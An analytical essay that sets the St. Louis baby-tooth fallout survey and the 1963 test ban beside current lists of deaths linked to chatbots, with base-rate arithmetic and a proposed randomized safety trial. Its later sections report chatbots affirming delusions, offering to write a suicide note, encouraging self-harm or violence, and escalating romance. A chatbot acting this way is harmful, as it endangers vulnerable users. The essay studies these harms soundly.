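From 1958, campaigners in St. Louis, Missouri, collected baby teeth and proved that nuclear weapons tests had put a radioactive substance into children's bodies, but they could not name a child whom it had made ill. The British parents who blamed the whooping cough vaccine could point to injured children, but they were probably wrong about the cause. The St. Louis survey became a famous argument for the 1963 treaty that stopped American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere. Americans then largely stopped discussing nuclear war, a much greater danger that the treaty did little to reduce. This episode is the closest historical test of displacement, the charge some people now make that chatbot deaths draw attention away from catastrophic AI risk.

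### Strontium-90 and the bomb

Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, which takes about 28 years to lose half its radioactivity. Open-air tests sent it high into the atmosphere, and rain washed it down onto pastures. Cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. The body treats strontium like calcium, so the strontium settled in children's growing bones and teeth, and scientists feared it would cause bone cancer and leukemia.

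No country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nuclear war had no recent victims, but nuclear testing did. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Most Americans, however, lived thousands of miles from the Pacific tests and could not see or taste the fallout in their milk.

In 1958 the US Public Health Service reported on milk from five cities, and the milk from St. Louis had the most strontium-90. According to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014), officials said a lifetime of drinking this milk would expose a person to only about a quarter of the safe limit. Many physicists doubted that any limit was safe. If the risk rises in proportion to the dose, as most experts now assume, a tiny risk spread over many millions of people will kill some of them, though nobody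 can tell which.

### Collecting the teeth

Scientists, doctors, clergy and civic volunteers had founded the Committee for Nuclear Information in St. Louis that March. More than half of its 185 charter members were women, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. The biologist Barry Commoner was a leading figure. In August the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that researchers measure fallout in baby teeth. Human bone was hard to obtain, and living bone constantly renews itself, but the crown of a tooth keeps the strontium it takes up while forming. In a front baby tooth, about a third of the crown forms before birth and the rest in infancy. Children lose these teeth at around seven, so each one is a record of fallout from about seven years earlier.

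The committee had to hurry because children born before the largest hydrogen bomb tests were already losing their baby teeth, and their parents were throwing the teeth away. The Baby Tooth Survey began in December 1958 under Louise Reiss, a physician who had offered to stuff envelopes before Commoner asked her to run the project, according to SNAC's *Reiss, Louise Z., 1920-*. Schools, dentists, libraries and children's television programs asked for teeth. Each child who sent one received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science." The committee had collected about 320,000 teeth by 1970.

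Volunteers filed each tooth with a card about the child, and dentists examined the tooth. A single tooth was too small to test accurately, so the researchers pooled teeth of the same type from children of similar age who had lived in the same area and been fed the same way, by breast or bottle. A laboratory measured the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium in each pool.

Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, which drew on 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. She found that teeth and bones took up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so teeth could stand in for bones. Alvarez and Mangano (2021), in *I gave my baby tooth to science*, give her main figures, which show that the level in bottle-fed children more than tripled in three years. Later researchers added more birth years:

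| Children born | Strontium-90 in front teeth (picocuries per gram of calcium) | Results published |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1951 | 0.188 | 1961 |
| Late 1954 | 0.588 | 1961 |
| 1957 | 2.56 | 1963 |
| Late 1963 and early 1964 | 10.6 | Early 1970s |

The 1957 figure comes from Rytömaa's *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Helsinki from Children Born in 1956-1963*, which summarized the St. Louis results before reporting a similar rise in Finland. The last comes from *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* by Rosenthal, whose university laboratory took over the measurements.

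A picocurie is a very small unit of radioactivity. At 0.588 picocuries per gram of calcium, one atom of strontium-90 decays in each gram about every 46 seconds, and at 10.6 picocuries, one decays about every two and a half seconds.

Popular accounts often cite a fiftyfold increase in strontium-90 in baby teeth between children born around 1950 and those born in 1963. The table supports this, since 10.6 divided by 0.188 is about 56. But children born in 1963 still had their baby teeth when the treaty was signed, so this figure could not have influenced it. It is also a poor measure of danger, because strontium-90 barely existed before the tests and almost any amount would be a large multiple of the earlier level.

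### A count of exposure

The survey counted exposure, not deaths or illnesses. Even so, it worked as a victim tally in most of the ways that matter politically.

Attribution was not a problem, at least for the source of the strontium-90 in children's teeth, because nature produces practically none of it. Parents could be sure that the strontium-90 in their child's tooth came from a bomb, whereas parents of a child with epilepsy could not know whether a vaccine had caused it.

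The teeth also came from particular children. They added less scientific evidence than one might expect, because Rosenthal found that the strontium-90 level in front teeth was consistently about 0.63 times the level in milk. Anyone with the milk figures could have made a good estimate. But parents had a personal connection to their own child's tooth that they didn't have to a government milk sample. Most victims' campaigns depend on a small number of bereaved families, but this one could recruit any parent in the city. One parent wrote to ask what strontium-90 was doing to "our children."

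Nobody could say whether the fallout had harmed the children. Yvonne Logan, who took over the survey in the early 1960s, wanted to follow their health for 10 to 15 years, but the committee never did, partly because it could not reliably measure an individual child's tooth. In the early 1970s Rosenthal still described the health effects as unknown. In 2011 Mangano, whose organization now holds about 100,000 of the teeth, reported with a colleague that men who had died of cancer by 50 had more than twice as much strontium-90 in their baby teeth as healthy men. They compared only 20 teeth with 40, and nobody has replicated the result.

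Estimates of the total harm vary widely. The chemist Linus Pauling warned that the tests carried out through 1958 would eventually cause about two million deaths of embryos and newborns, according to History News Network's *Children’s Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing* (2021). Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, suggested that the radiation might be helpful. Alvarez and Mangano cite a much later estimate by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that worldwide fallout caused 15,000 fatal cancers among Americans alive between 1951 and 2000, but they object that this estimate left out radiation from particles people breathed in or swallowed. They also cite an economist's estimate that the Nevada tests alone had caused 395,000 to 695,000 American deaths by 1973.

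If the lower figure is right, fallout killed an average of about 300 Americans a year, while drunk driving killed many thousands. Even the highest figure is far below the tens of millions of deaths a nuclear war could have caused in a few days.

### The teeth and the treaty

The dates don't support the local legend that the teeth led President Kennedy to sign the treaty. The St. Louis Beacon's *Baby teeth from the '50s still helping medicine* (2008) is typical in saying that the teeth, along with a rise in childhood cancers, "convinced" him.

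Opposition to testing was already strong before anyone had measured fallout in children's teeth. Adlai Stevenson had made fallout an issue in the 1956 presidential election, and in January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from 9,235 scientists. The United States and the Soviet Union suspended their tests late that year. The tooth survey had only just begun and would publish no results for three years, although the Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that it probably contributed to President Eisenhower's decision to halt testing. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 77 percent of Americans wanted the pause to continue by late 1959.

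Another story is that Kennedy telephoned Reiss at home in 1961 to discuss her findings. The Week's *Louise Reiss, 1920–2011* reports that her young son answered, and the story appears to depend on his memory. Kennedy may well have called, but the call did not stop him from resuming American tests in the atmosphere in April 1962, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing the previous autumn.

Reiss's husband, Eric, also a physician, described the findings to the Senate in August 1963. The three governments had already signed the treaty on August 5, so his testimony could have affected only whether the Senate approved it.

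There is better evidence that Kennedy worried about fallout in general. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, discussed the tooth results with him, according to Alvarez and Mangano. They also quote an account in which an adviser told Kennedy that rain brought fallout to the ground. Kennedy looked out of the window, asked whether there was fallout in the rain outside, and said nothing for several minutes. When he argued for the treaty, he asked Americans to care about statistical victims, saying that children and grandchildren were "not merely statistics toward which we can be indifferent" (The Nation, 2026).

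The survey probably mattered more to the public and the Senate. Women Strike for Peace, a grassroots group started in the Washington area in 1961, soon organized demonstrations by about 50,000 women in 60 cities. Cora Weiss, one of its founders, sent her own children's teeth to be tested and later recalled that members traveled the country teaching newspaper editors "how to spell strontium-90," according to The East Hampton Star's *Cora Weiss, 91, Nobel Peace Prize Nominee* (2025). Commoner used almost the same words about the parents who wrote to the Senate. He believed their letters won over senators because the parents could explain exactly why strontium-90 was dangerous.

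Commoner had led the campaign and had reason to rate its influence highly. He remembered the Senate as full of cold warriors who were unlikely to approve the treaty. But senators approved it overwhelmingly in September 1963, with strong support from the public and the press. Well-informed letters may have increased the majority without deciding the result.

Diplomacy and fear of war explain more of the timing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war, and both governments then wanted to reduce tension. They had been discussing a ban on all tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The United States insisted on seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Inspections mattered mainly for underground tests, which other countries could mistake for earthquakes. The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving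 underground tests out of the ban.

The treaty therefore permitted the kind of test that put the least fallout into milk. The argument over inspections is enough to explain this exception, so the tooth survey did not cause it. But public concern about fallout made a partial ban easier to celebrate as a victory.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty was a victory for children's health. In Rosenthal's figures, strontium-90 in St. Louis milk fell from about 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in early 1964 to about 9 by 1967. It then stopped falling, probably in part because France and China had not signed the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

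### From activism to apathy

Boyer collected evidence that public concern about nuclear war then fell sharply. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 percent did. In a 1969 Gallup poll that asked for the two or three most important problems, 2 percent mentioned nuclear war.

The last figure overstates the change because the 1959 category covered war in general, and in 1969, 63 percent named the Vietnam War. The fall from 64 to 16 percent is a fairer comparison and still very large. People still thought nuclear war would be terrible, and their beliefs about it seem to have changed much less than the attention they gave it.

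The organizations shrank too. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, had drawn thousands to a rally at Madison Square Garden in 1960. At a board meeting in 1966, nuclear disarmament was item nine on an agenda mostly about Vietnam, and in 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its full name. The St. Louis committee became the Committee for Environmental Information and turned to other kinds of pollution.

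Boyer did not think the danger had shrunk to match. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, some of them fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. That comparison is a little misleading because the earlier period included the pause of almost three years, but testing certainly continued. The United States exploded 215 nuclear devices in the atmosphere and more than 800 underground, and most of the underground tests took place between the treaty and 1992, when testing stopped. Engineers also developed missiles that could carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. In 1975 the physicist Bernard Feld called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster."

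Boyer attributes the apathy partly to the treaty. It looked like progress, so people assumed the danger was receding, and nuclear weapons lost their immediacy once the tests had moved underground and out of the news. He quotes the psychiatrist Jerome Frank, who observed in 1967 that missiles "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled." Strontium-90 couldn't be either, but the tooth survey had given parents tangible evidence of it, and nobody found an equivalent for missiles in silos.

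Displacement is only part of Boyer's explanation. He also blames optimism about nuclear power, which made atomic energy seem less threatening, and military strategy so technical that ordinary citizens felt unable to question it. The official theory of deterrence, in which each side avoids war because the other could destroy it in return, also offered some reassurance. His last explanation is the Vietnam War and the student radicals who opposed it.

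### Other reasons people stopped worrying

Boyer found some truth in two popular theories, that people had numbed themselves to an unbearable threat and that the military and its contractors had shaped opinion. But he thought neither was enough to explain why concern rose and fell, because the threat and the arms industry had been there all along. It is also useful to check whether the remaining explanations can account for those changes in concern.

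Vietnam cannot have started the decline, because the Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the United States greatly expanded the war in February 1965. Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had already written in January 1964 that Americans' acute concern had not lasted. Vietnam probably did much to keep nuclear weapons off the agenda afterward. Women Strike for Peace became a leading opponent of the war, and SANE's executive director wrote that the organization would much rather have worked on disarmament but had no choice. The war was killing thousands of people and students faced the draft, so activists put this visible harm ahead of a nuclear war that might never happen.

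The thaw in relations with the Soviet Union is harder to separate from the treaty, because the treaty was part of it. Rabinowitch listed both, along with the end of the Cuban crisis. Boyer accepts that people had some reason to relax. The danger depends on how likely war is as well as on how many weapons there are, and war became less likely after 1962. Public concern might still have fallen sharply if the treaty had banned every test, or if the two sides had reached some other agreement that did nothing about fallout.

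The revival of the movement in the late 1970s is another reason not to give fallout too much weight. Americans became alarmed about nuclear weapons again even though their government was still testing underground. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes this to worse relations with the Soviet Union, the end of the Vietnam War, and radioactive contamination from nuclear power plants. The contamination was a visible harm, like fallout in the 1950s, but the other two causes had nothing to do with radiation.

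While the tests continued, concern about fallout seems to have helped the campaign against nuclear war. The two fears grew together after 1954. SANE used worried parents to build support for a test ban, then asked the same people to march against the arms race. In 1959, when newspapers were covering strontium-90 heavily, a large majority still named war as the most urgent problem. If the treaty displaced concern about nuclear war, it did so by solving the smaller problem of fallout, after which many people who had joined because of fallout stopped campaigning or moved on to other causes.

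How much harm this did depends on what the campaigners might have achieved if they had stayed. Declassified figures show that the American arsenal grew from fewer than 2,000 warheads in 1954 to about 28,000 in 1963, then peaked at about 31,000 in 1967 before shrinking. It therefore grew fastest during the years of the loudest protest, which did little to slow it. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to roughly 30,000 in 1980, but American campaigners had little influence in Moscow.

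### What came after the treaty

Supporters of the treaty can reply that it was a first step. More agreements followed, including the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The 1972 agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) limited each superpower to two systems for shooting down missiles and froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

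Boyer was unimpressed by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT I. The countries most likely to build a bomb had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and he quotes an analyst who wrote in 1972 that nobody expected it to last without substantial disarmament. SALT I limited launchers but allowed each missile to carry more warheads. One researcher complained that the superpowers had given up weapons systems only to replace them with newer ones.

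That judgment now looks too harsh on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every country has since joined. Only a handful of countries have built nuclear weapons since 1968, far fewer than many people feared at the time. The test ban came before the treaty, but that does not prove it made the treaty possible, since both superpowers had their own reasons to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Officials negotiated the later treaties while the public paid little attention, so arms control did not always need a mass movement.

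Public pressure might have had more effect on a plan for missile defenses in North Dakota, which critics thought would speed up the arms race. In 1967 Wiesner, who had discussed the baby teeth with Kennedy, was surprised to find little public concern about missile defense, for or against. Protests followed, but Boyer describes the debate as mostly confined to specialists. The Senate narrowly approved the plan in August 1969, and a letter-writing campaign like the one Commoner remembered from 1963 might have changed the result.

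## Counting deaths linked to chatbots

No test can show that a conversation with a chatbot led to a suicide, whereas scientists at the St. Louis laboratory could measure the strontium-90 in a tooth and be sure that it came from a bomb. People who count these deaths rely on news stories, lawsuits and whatever chat logs families release, and they use very different rules to compile their lists.

Some of the conversations are appalling, and a company can be at fault for a single death whatever the overall numbers are. But the lists of deaths linked to chatbots are far too short to show whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides.

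### The lists and what they admit

LLMDeathCount is a website that lists deaths its creators attribute to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. It listed 23 deaths in March 2026, according to MEXC's *LLM deaths reach 23 after man dies* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website. The dead were aged 13 to 83, and the site linked 16 of the deaths to ChatGPT. Its aims are to remember the dead, warn people about AI and call out "the corporations that are responsible," according to a description the forum user brianpeiris posted in *LLMDeathCount.com*.

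The site's rule for inclusion seems loose. Most of the cases are suicides, but the two most recent deaths in March appear to have been of two men in South Korea. Police accused a woman of murdering them after consulting ChatGPT, and the men may never have used a chatbot. Yet the site had apparently not added the eight people who died in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, had banned the killer's account months earlier over posts about gun violence. Adding those eight would have raised the total by a third. Another list, which volunteers edit online, does include them.

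The Human Line Project, a Canadian nonprofit, collects accounts of people who became delusional while talking to chatbots, only some of whom died. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, became interested in the subject after his uncle decided that ChatGPT was sentient and began cutting off his family. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that the project had almost 450 stories from 31 countries by June 2026. Brisson hopes the stories will lead to regulation. Users and families submit them, so they are not a fair sample of chatbot users.

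The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which could. In August 2025 a Connecticut man killed his mother and then himself. The OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025) classes this as an incident because ChatGPT had played "a pivotal role" by agreeing with his paranoid beliefs. The classification was based on press articles and came long before any court could examine the evidence.

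Entries in the OECD's monitor do not correspond to individual deaths. *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025) combines at least 12 hospitalizations and one death. It draws mainly on one psychiatrist's reports, and its summary is marked as AI-generated. *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025) includes an opinion article among its incidents.

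Court records offer a firmer count, but of lawsuits rather than deaths. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found at least 75 lawsuits in September 2026 over alleged harms from chatbots, many involving children and some involving deaths. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints from one week in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Those eight share large identical passages, so the number of lawsuits can rise without a similar rise in the number of people harmed.

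### Four claims about a death

A name on one of these lists could support any of four claims:

- The person used a chatbot.
- The chatbot responded badly.
- The conversation contributed to the death.
- Without the chatbot, the person would still be alive.

Chat logs usually settle whether someone used a chatbot, although in a murder the user may have been the killer.

Logs can also show that a chatbot responded badly. According to NPR, ChatGPT offered to help Adam Raine write a suicide note. OpenAI has replied that the chatbot also directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts can be true, and a reader who has seen only the passages one side chose cannot weigh them properly. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), even clinicians who rated responses about suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance agreed with each other only 71 to 77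 percent of the time.

It is harder to show that a conversation contributed to a death. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, blames ChatGPT for convincing Mathias that a person of good character was bound to suffer. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of the boy's sessions. The count shows what the sessions were about, but not how he would have felt without them. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, psychiatrists have been wary of saying that chatbots cause psychosis outright, though some expect long conversations to prove a risk factor.

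Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, found that by late October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Several cases had ended in settlements, which do not establish what caused the harm. In December, judges were still considering whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

It may be easiest to argue that someone would otherwise be alive when the death was not a suicide. A 76-year-old man in New Jersey set out for New York to meet a Meta chatbot persona that had told him she was real. He fell on the way to the train and died of his injuries. He had been having episodes of confusion, but without the chatbot he would have had no reason to make the trip. In Seattle, a woman with epilepsy died of a seizure after ChatGPT gave her a plan for reducing her medication. She might have stopped taking it anyway, but the chain of events is short and doctors understand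 each step.

Suicides are harder to attribute because a person may have been in danger for years. The published evidence shows that chatbots responded badly in several of these cases and makes it plausible that some responses contributed to a death. It does not establish for any of the suicides that the person would otherwise have lived.

### How many users would have died anyway

In late 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. The world suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT had no effect on anyone and its users were typical of the world's population, the expected number of suicides among them would be 800,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 72,000 a year, or nearly 200 a day.

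Users are not typical, and the answer depends on who they are and how often they use it:

| Assumption | Expected suicides a year with no effect |
|---|---|
| 800 million users, world rate | 72,000 |
| 900 million users, the number reported by June 2026 | 81,000 |
| 800 million users, with young children removed from the world rate | 90,000 |
| 800 million users, all with the American rate of about 14 per 100,000 | 112,000 |
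| 800 million users, counting only deaths on a day when the person used ChatGPT, if everyone uses it one day a week | 10,300 |

The third figure assumes that children under 13 make up a fifth of the world's population and almost never die by suicide, so the rate for everyone else is 9/0.8, or 11.25 per 100,000. But ChatGPT's adult users are probably younger than adults in general, and older people have higher suicide rates in most countries, so the true figure could be lower.

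The last figure is one-seventh of 72,000. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day would almost always have used it on the day of their death, just as a baby who has three vaccinations in a year will sometimes fall ill soon after one by chance. The figure also assumes that people use chatbots as much as usual during a crisis, when some may stop and others may write for hours.

In the United States alone, about 49,000 people die by suicide each year. Mills Rodrigo cites a survey in which 52 percent of Americans used chatbots weekly. If chatbot users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, about 25,000 of these deaths would be among weekly users.

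LLMDeathCount lists 23 deaths over about three years. If chatbots raised or lowered the suicide rate among ChatGPT's users by just 1 percent, there would be 720 more or fewer deaths a year, about 30 times the number on the whole list. Chatbots could have been decisive in all 23 deaths and still have saved lives overall.

National statistics are too coarse to detect a small effect of chatbots on suicide. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems who turn to chatbots for support, notes that the American suicide rate rose 37 percent between 2000 and 2018 and has stayed near record highs since. Chatbots cannot explain that rise, because ChatGPT was not released until 2022. A 1 percent change now would mean about 490 American deaths a year, and changes from other causes could easily hide it.

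Campaigners and journalists often report these deaths without the number of users. *ChatGPT Now Linked to Way More Deaths Than the Caffeinated Lemonade*, published by Dupré in late 2025, compared nine publicly reported deaths tied to ChatGPT with two tied to a highly caffeinated lemonade that the restaurant chain Panera had withdrawn. The lemonade would have needed about 178 million drinkers, more than half the population of the United States, to have as few reported deaths per user as ChatGPT. The article's total is also uncertain, since its photo caption gives "at least eight."

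### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI can see far more conversations than any outside group. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million and 560,000 people, though some may be in both groups.

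These figures describe distress among users. OpenAI did not say how much of it ChatGPT had caused or compare users with people who don't use chatbots, so the estimates can't show whether users are unusually distressed. By these estimates, signs of suicidal planning are far more common than suicide. An expected 72,000 deaths a year is about 1,400 a week, so roughly 870 users show such signs for every expected death.

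The estimates could also be badly off. OpenAI says its system has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. A rate of 0.15 percent is 15 users in 10,000. If the system wrongly flagged only one user in 2,000, five of those 15 would be mistakes. The system could also miss people who write about suicide indirectly. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, so a later increase would not necessarily mean more users were in danger.

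The company also reported that an update had cut by about 65 percent the share of responses on suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards. Without the starting rate, outsiders cannot work out how many people still got a poor response. On a set of difficult test conversations, the updated model met the standards 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent. OpenAI chose those conversations because its models were likely to fail in them, so the 9 percent failure rate cannot be applied to the 1.2 million users.

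### Who is missing from the lists

A death can be counted as linked to a chatbot only if someone finds the conversation. In Colorado, police examined the phone of Juliana Montoya, a 13-year-old who had died by suicide, and found her exchanges with chatbots. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, her parents and her best friend but told a chatbot. Her parents discovered the conversations about five months after her death. Many families never gain access to the person's phone or never think to check it, and death certificates do not record chatbot use.

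Publicity leads more people to report cases, as it can with vaccine injuries. The Pulitzer Center published an account of a man who had a mental health crisis while talking to the chatbot Grok and, months later, came across a news article about Brisson's support group. Publicity may also lead families to blame a chatbot too much. Conversations with a chatbot leave a transcript, while most other influences on a person's last weeks do not.

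People whom chatbots have helped are even harder to find. Someone who calls a crisis line on a chatbot's advice and survives has no lawsuit to file and may not know whether the advice saved them. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, Dupré (2026) reports on a research paper that links emotional relationships with chatbots to self-harm and worsening symptoms, but also to short-term reductions in loneliness. In one randomized trial, American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more with a chatbot built for therapy than a group still waiting for treatment. However, most people who turn to chatbots in distress use general-purpose ones.

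American regulators treat driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises, differently from chatbots. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies must report these crashes whether or not the system was to blame, so the count does not depend on a family hiring a lawyer or a reporter taking an interest. Regulators still can't calculate a crash rate from these reports, because companies do not have to report how many miles people drive with the systems on.

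A similar rule for chatbots might cover every suicide by someone who had used one in the previous week. Companies would need access to death records to know which users had died. They would report tens of thousands of deaths each year, most of them unrelated to chatbot use, but researchers would have a nearly complete set of cases to compare with other users.

### What submitted chat logs show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest look so far at harmful conversations. The team collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, some through the Human Line Project, and used an AI model to label 391,562 messages. Two researchers then checked every message the model had labeled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 labeled suicidal but only 82 of the 133 labeled violent, which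 shows that automatic counts of rare messages can be unreliable.

Chatbots responded to the suicidal messages by acknowledging the person's feelings about two-thirds of the time. They discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 percent of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 percent. They discouraged violence in only 17 percent of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17 percent in one passage and a third elsewhere.

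Ten percent of 69 messages is about seven, enough to prove that chatbots sometimes respond terribly to people in danger. One of the 19 users died by suicide. But the figure is not an estimate of how often this happens to users in general, because the researchers sought out people who believed a chatbot had harmed them and dropped logs that showed no sign of delusion. Also, about 81 percent of the chats were with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's default.

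The logs give some idea of how a conversation could make things worse. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next few messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either side sent a romantic message. The chatbot's affectionate replies may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked longer and invited more of those replies. Mills Rodrigo describes related work on the same users which suggests that people often introduce a delusion and the chatbot then helps sustain it. If so, asking only whether the chatbot started the delusion is misleading.

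Brisson says that of the conversations in his collection that ended in delusion or psychosis, only about 5 percent began with someone seeking therapy. Many began with practical tasks, which makes it hard to identify people at risk in advance.

### A study that could settle it

A simple comparison of chatbot users with other people would mislead, because distress may lead people to use chatbots. People who discuss suicide with ChatGPT would die by suicide more often than other users even if it gave perfect answers. Comparing each person's final week of life with earlier weeks has a similar problem, since a worsening crisis could cause both heavier use and the death.

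The best solution is random assignment. Companies update their chatbots constantly, and a company could give a new safeguard to a randomly chosen group of users some months before everyone else. Independent researchers could then match both groups to death and hospital records, under strict privacy rules. Any difference between the groups larger than chance would explain would be an effect of the safeguard.

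The groups would have to be enormous. Suppose the older version led to 10 percent more suicides than the new one, and researchers wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level. A standard approximation gives the number of deaths they would need to observe:

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.1)² ≈ 3,450

The study would need about 1,725 suicides in each group. At 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, that means following about 19 million users in each group for a year. No university could run such a study, but 38 million people are only about 4 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. A study that counted hospital visits for self-harm could be smaller, because they are much more common than suicides.

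Such a trial would show whether one design is safer than another, which is what a regulator most needs to know. It would not show whether there would be fewer suicides without chatbots, because both groups would use a chatbot. Nobody appears to have published a study of either question on this scale. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases with researchers. Those records would help explain how harm happens, but without a comparison group they would have the same weakness as voluntary reports of vaccine injuries.

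### Deaths that a chatbot list leaves out

Lists of people harmed by conversations with chatbots exclude most other ways AI could kill. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision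 and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

Base rates are irrelevant here because a weapon plainly killed the children. The dispute is about which human or technical errors led it to hit them. If AI contributed, the strike caused about five times as many AI-linked deaths as LLMDeathCount had listed by March. None of the strike's victims had been talking to a chatbot, so they would not belong on that site or in the Human Line Project's collection. The OECD's definition is broader and could cover the strike.

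A death toll also leaves out disasters that did not happen. LLMDeathCount lists Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, because he died by suicide after months of conversation with Google's Gemini. His father's lawsuit alleges that Gemini had also encouraged him to commit mass violence. MEXC reports that he went armed to a storage building to stop a truck that Gemini had told him about, but no truck came. Google said that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. Unlike a death toll, the OECD's monitor could record such a near miss as a hazard even if nobody had died, but it depends on news coverage, and reporters might never have heard of the episode if he had lived.

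## From bereaved parents to chatbot laws

Legislators acted before there was a reliable count of victims. By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, the AI systems people use for friendship, romance or emotional support (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Three bereaved families did much of the campaigning, but one of the mothers asked her governor to veto her state's law.

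### Three families sue

Juliana Peralta, the 13-year-old from Colorado whose phone the police examined, died in November 2023. She had been using chatbots from Character.AI, a company that lets people create AI characters and talk to them. NPR reported that the chatbots had started sexual conversations she had not asked for. Sewell Setzer III, 14, of Florida, died in February 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His parents allege that the chatbot sexually groomed him. Adam Raine, who had confided in ChatGPT, died at 16.

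All three families sued. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, won the first important ruling. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected it. In May 2025 a Florida judge rejected that defense and let the case go ahead as a claim about a defective product, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

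Character.AI settled with Garcia, Juliana's mother Cynthia Montoya and other families in January 2026. The settlements avoided a trial but also prevented a higher court from reviewing the Florida ruling. The Raines' case against OpenAI continues.

The companies acted faster than most legislatures. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued, including alerts to parents when ChatGPT detects that a teenager is in acute distress. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from its chatbots, which is stricter than most of the laws that followed. Meta, Google, Snap and xAI also added protections for young users. The committee's analysis lists these changes without assessing how well they work. Companies can also withdraw voluntary safeguards at any time, which is one reason the families still wanted laws.

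### Help from the social media campaign

The families joined an existing movement. ParentsSOS, a group of parents who blame online harms for their children's deaths, had been campaigning for the Kids Online Safety Act, which senators first introduced in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The bill would give social media companies a "duty of care," a legal duty to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression in children.

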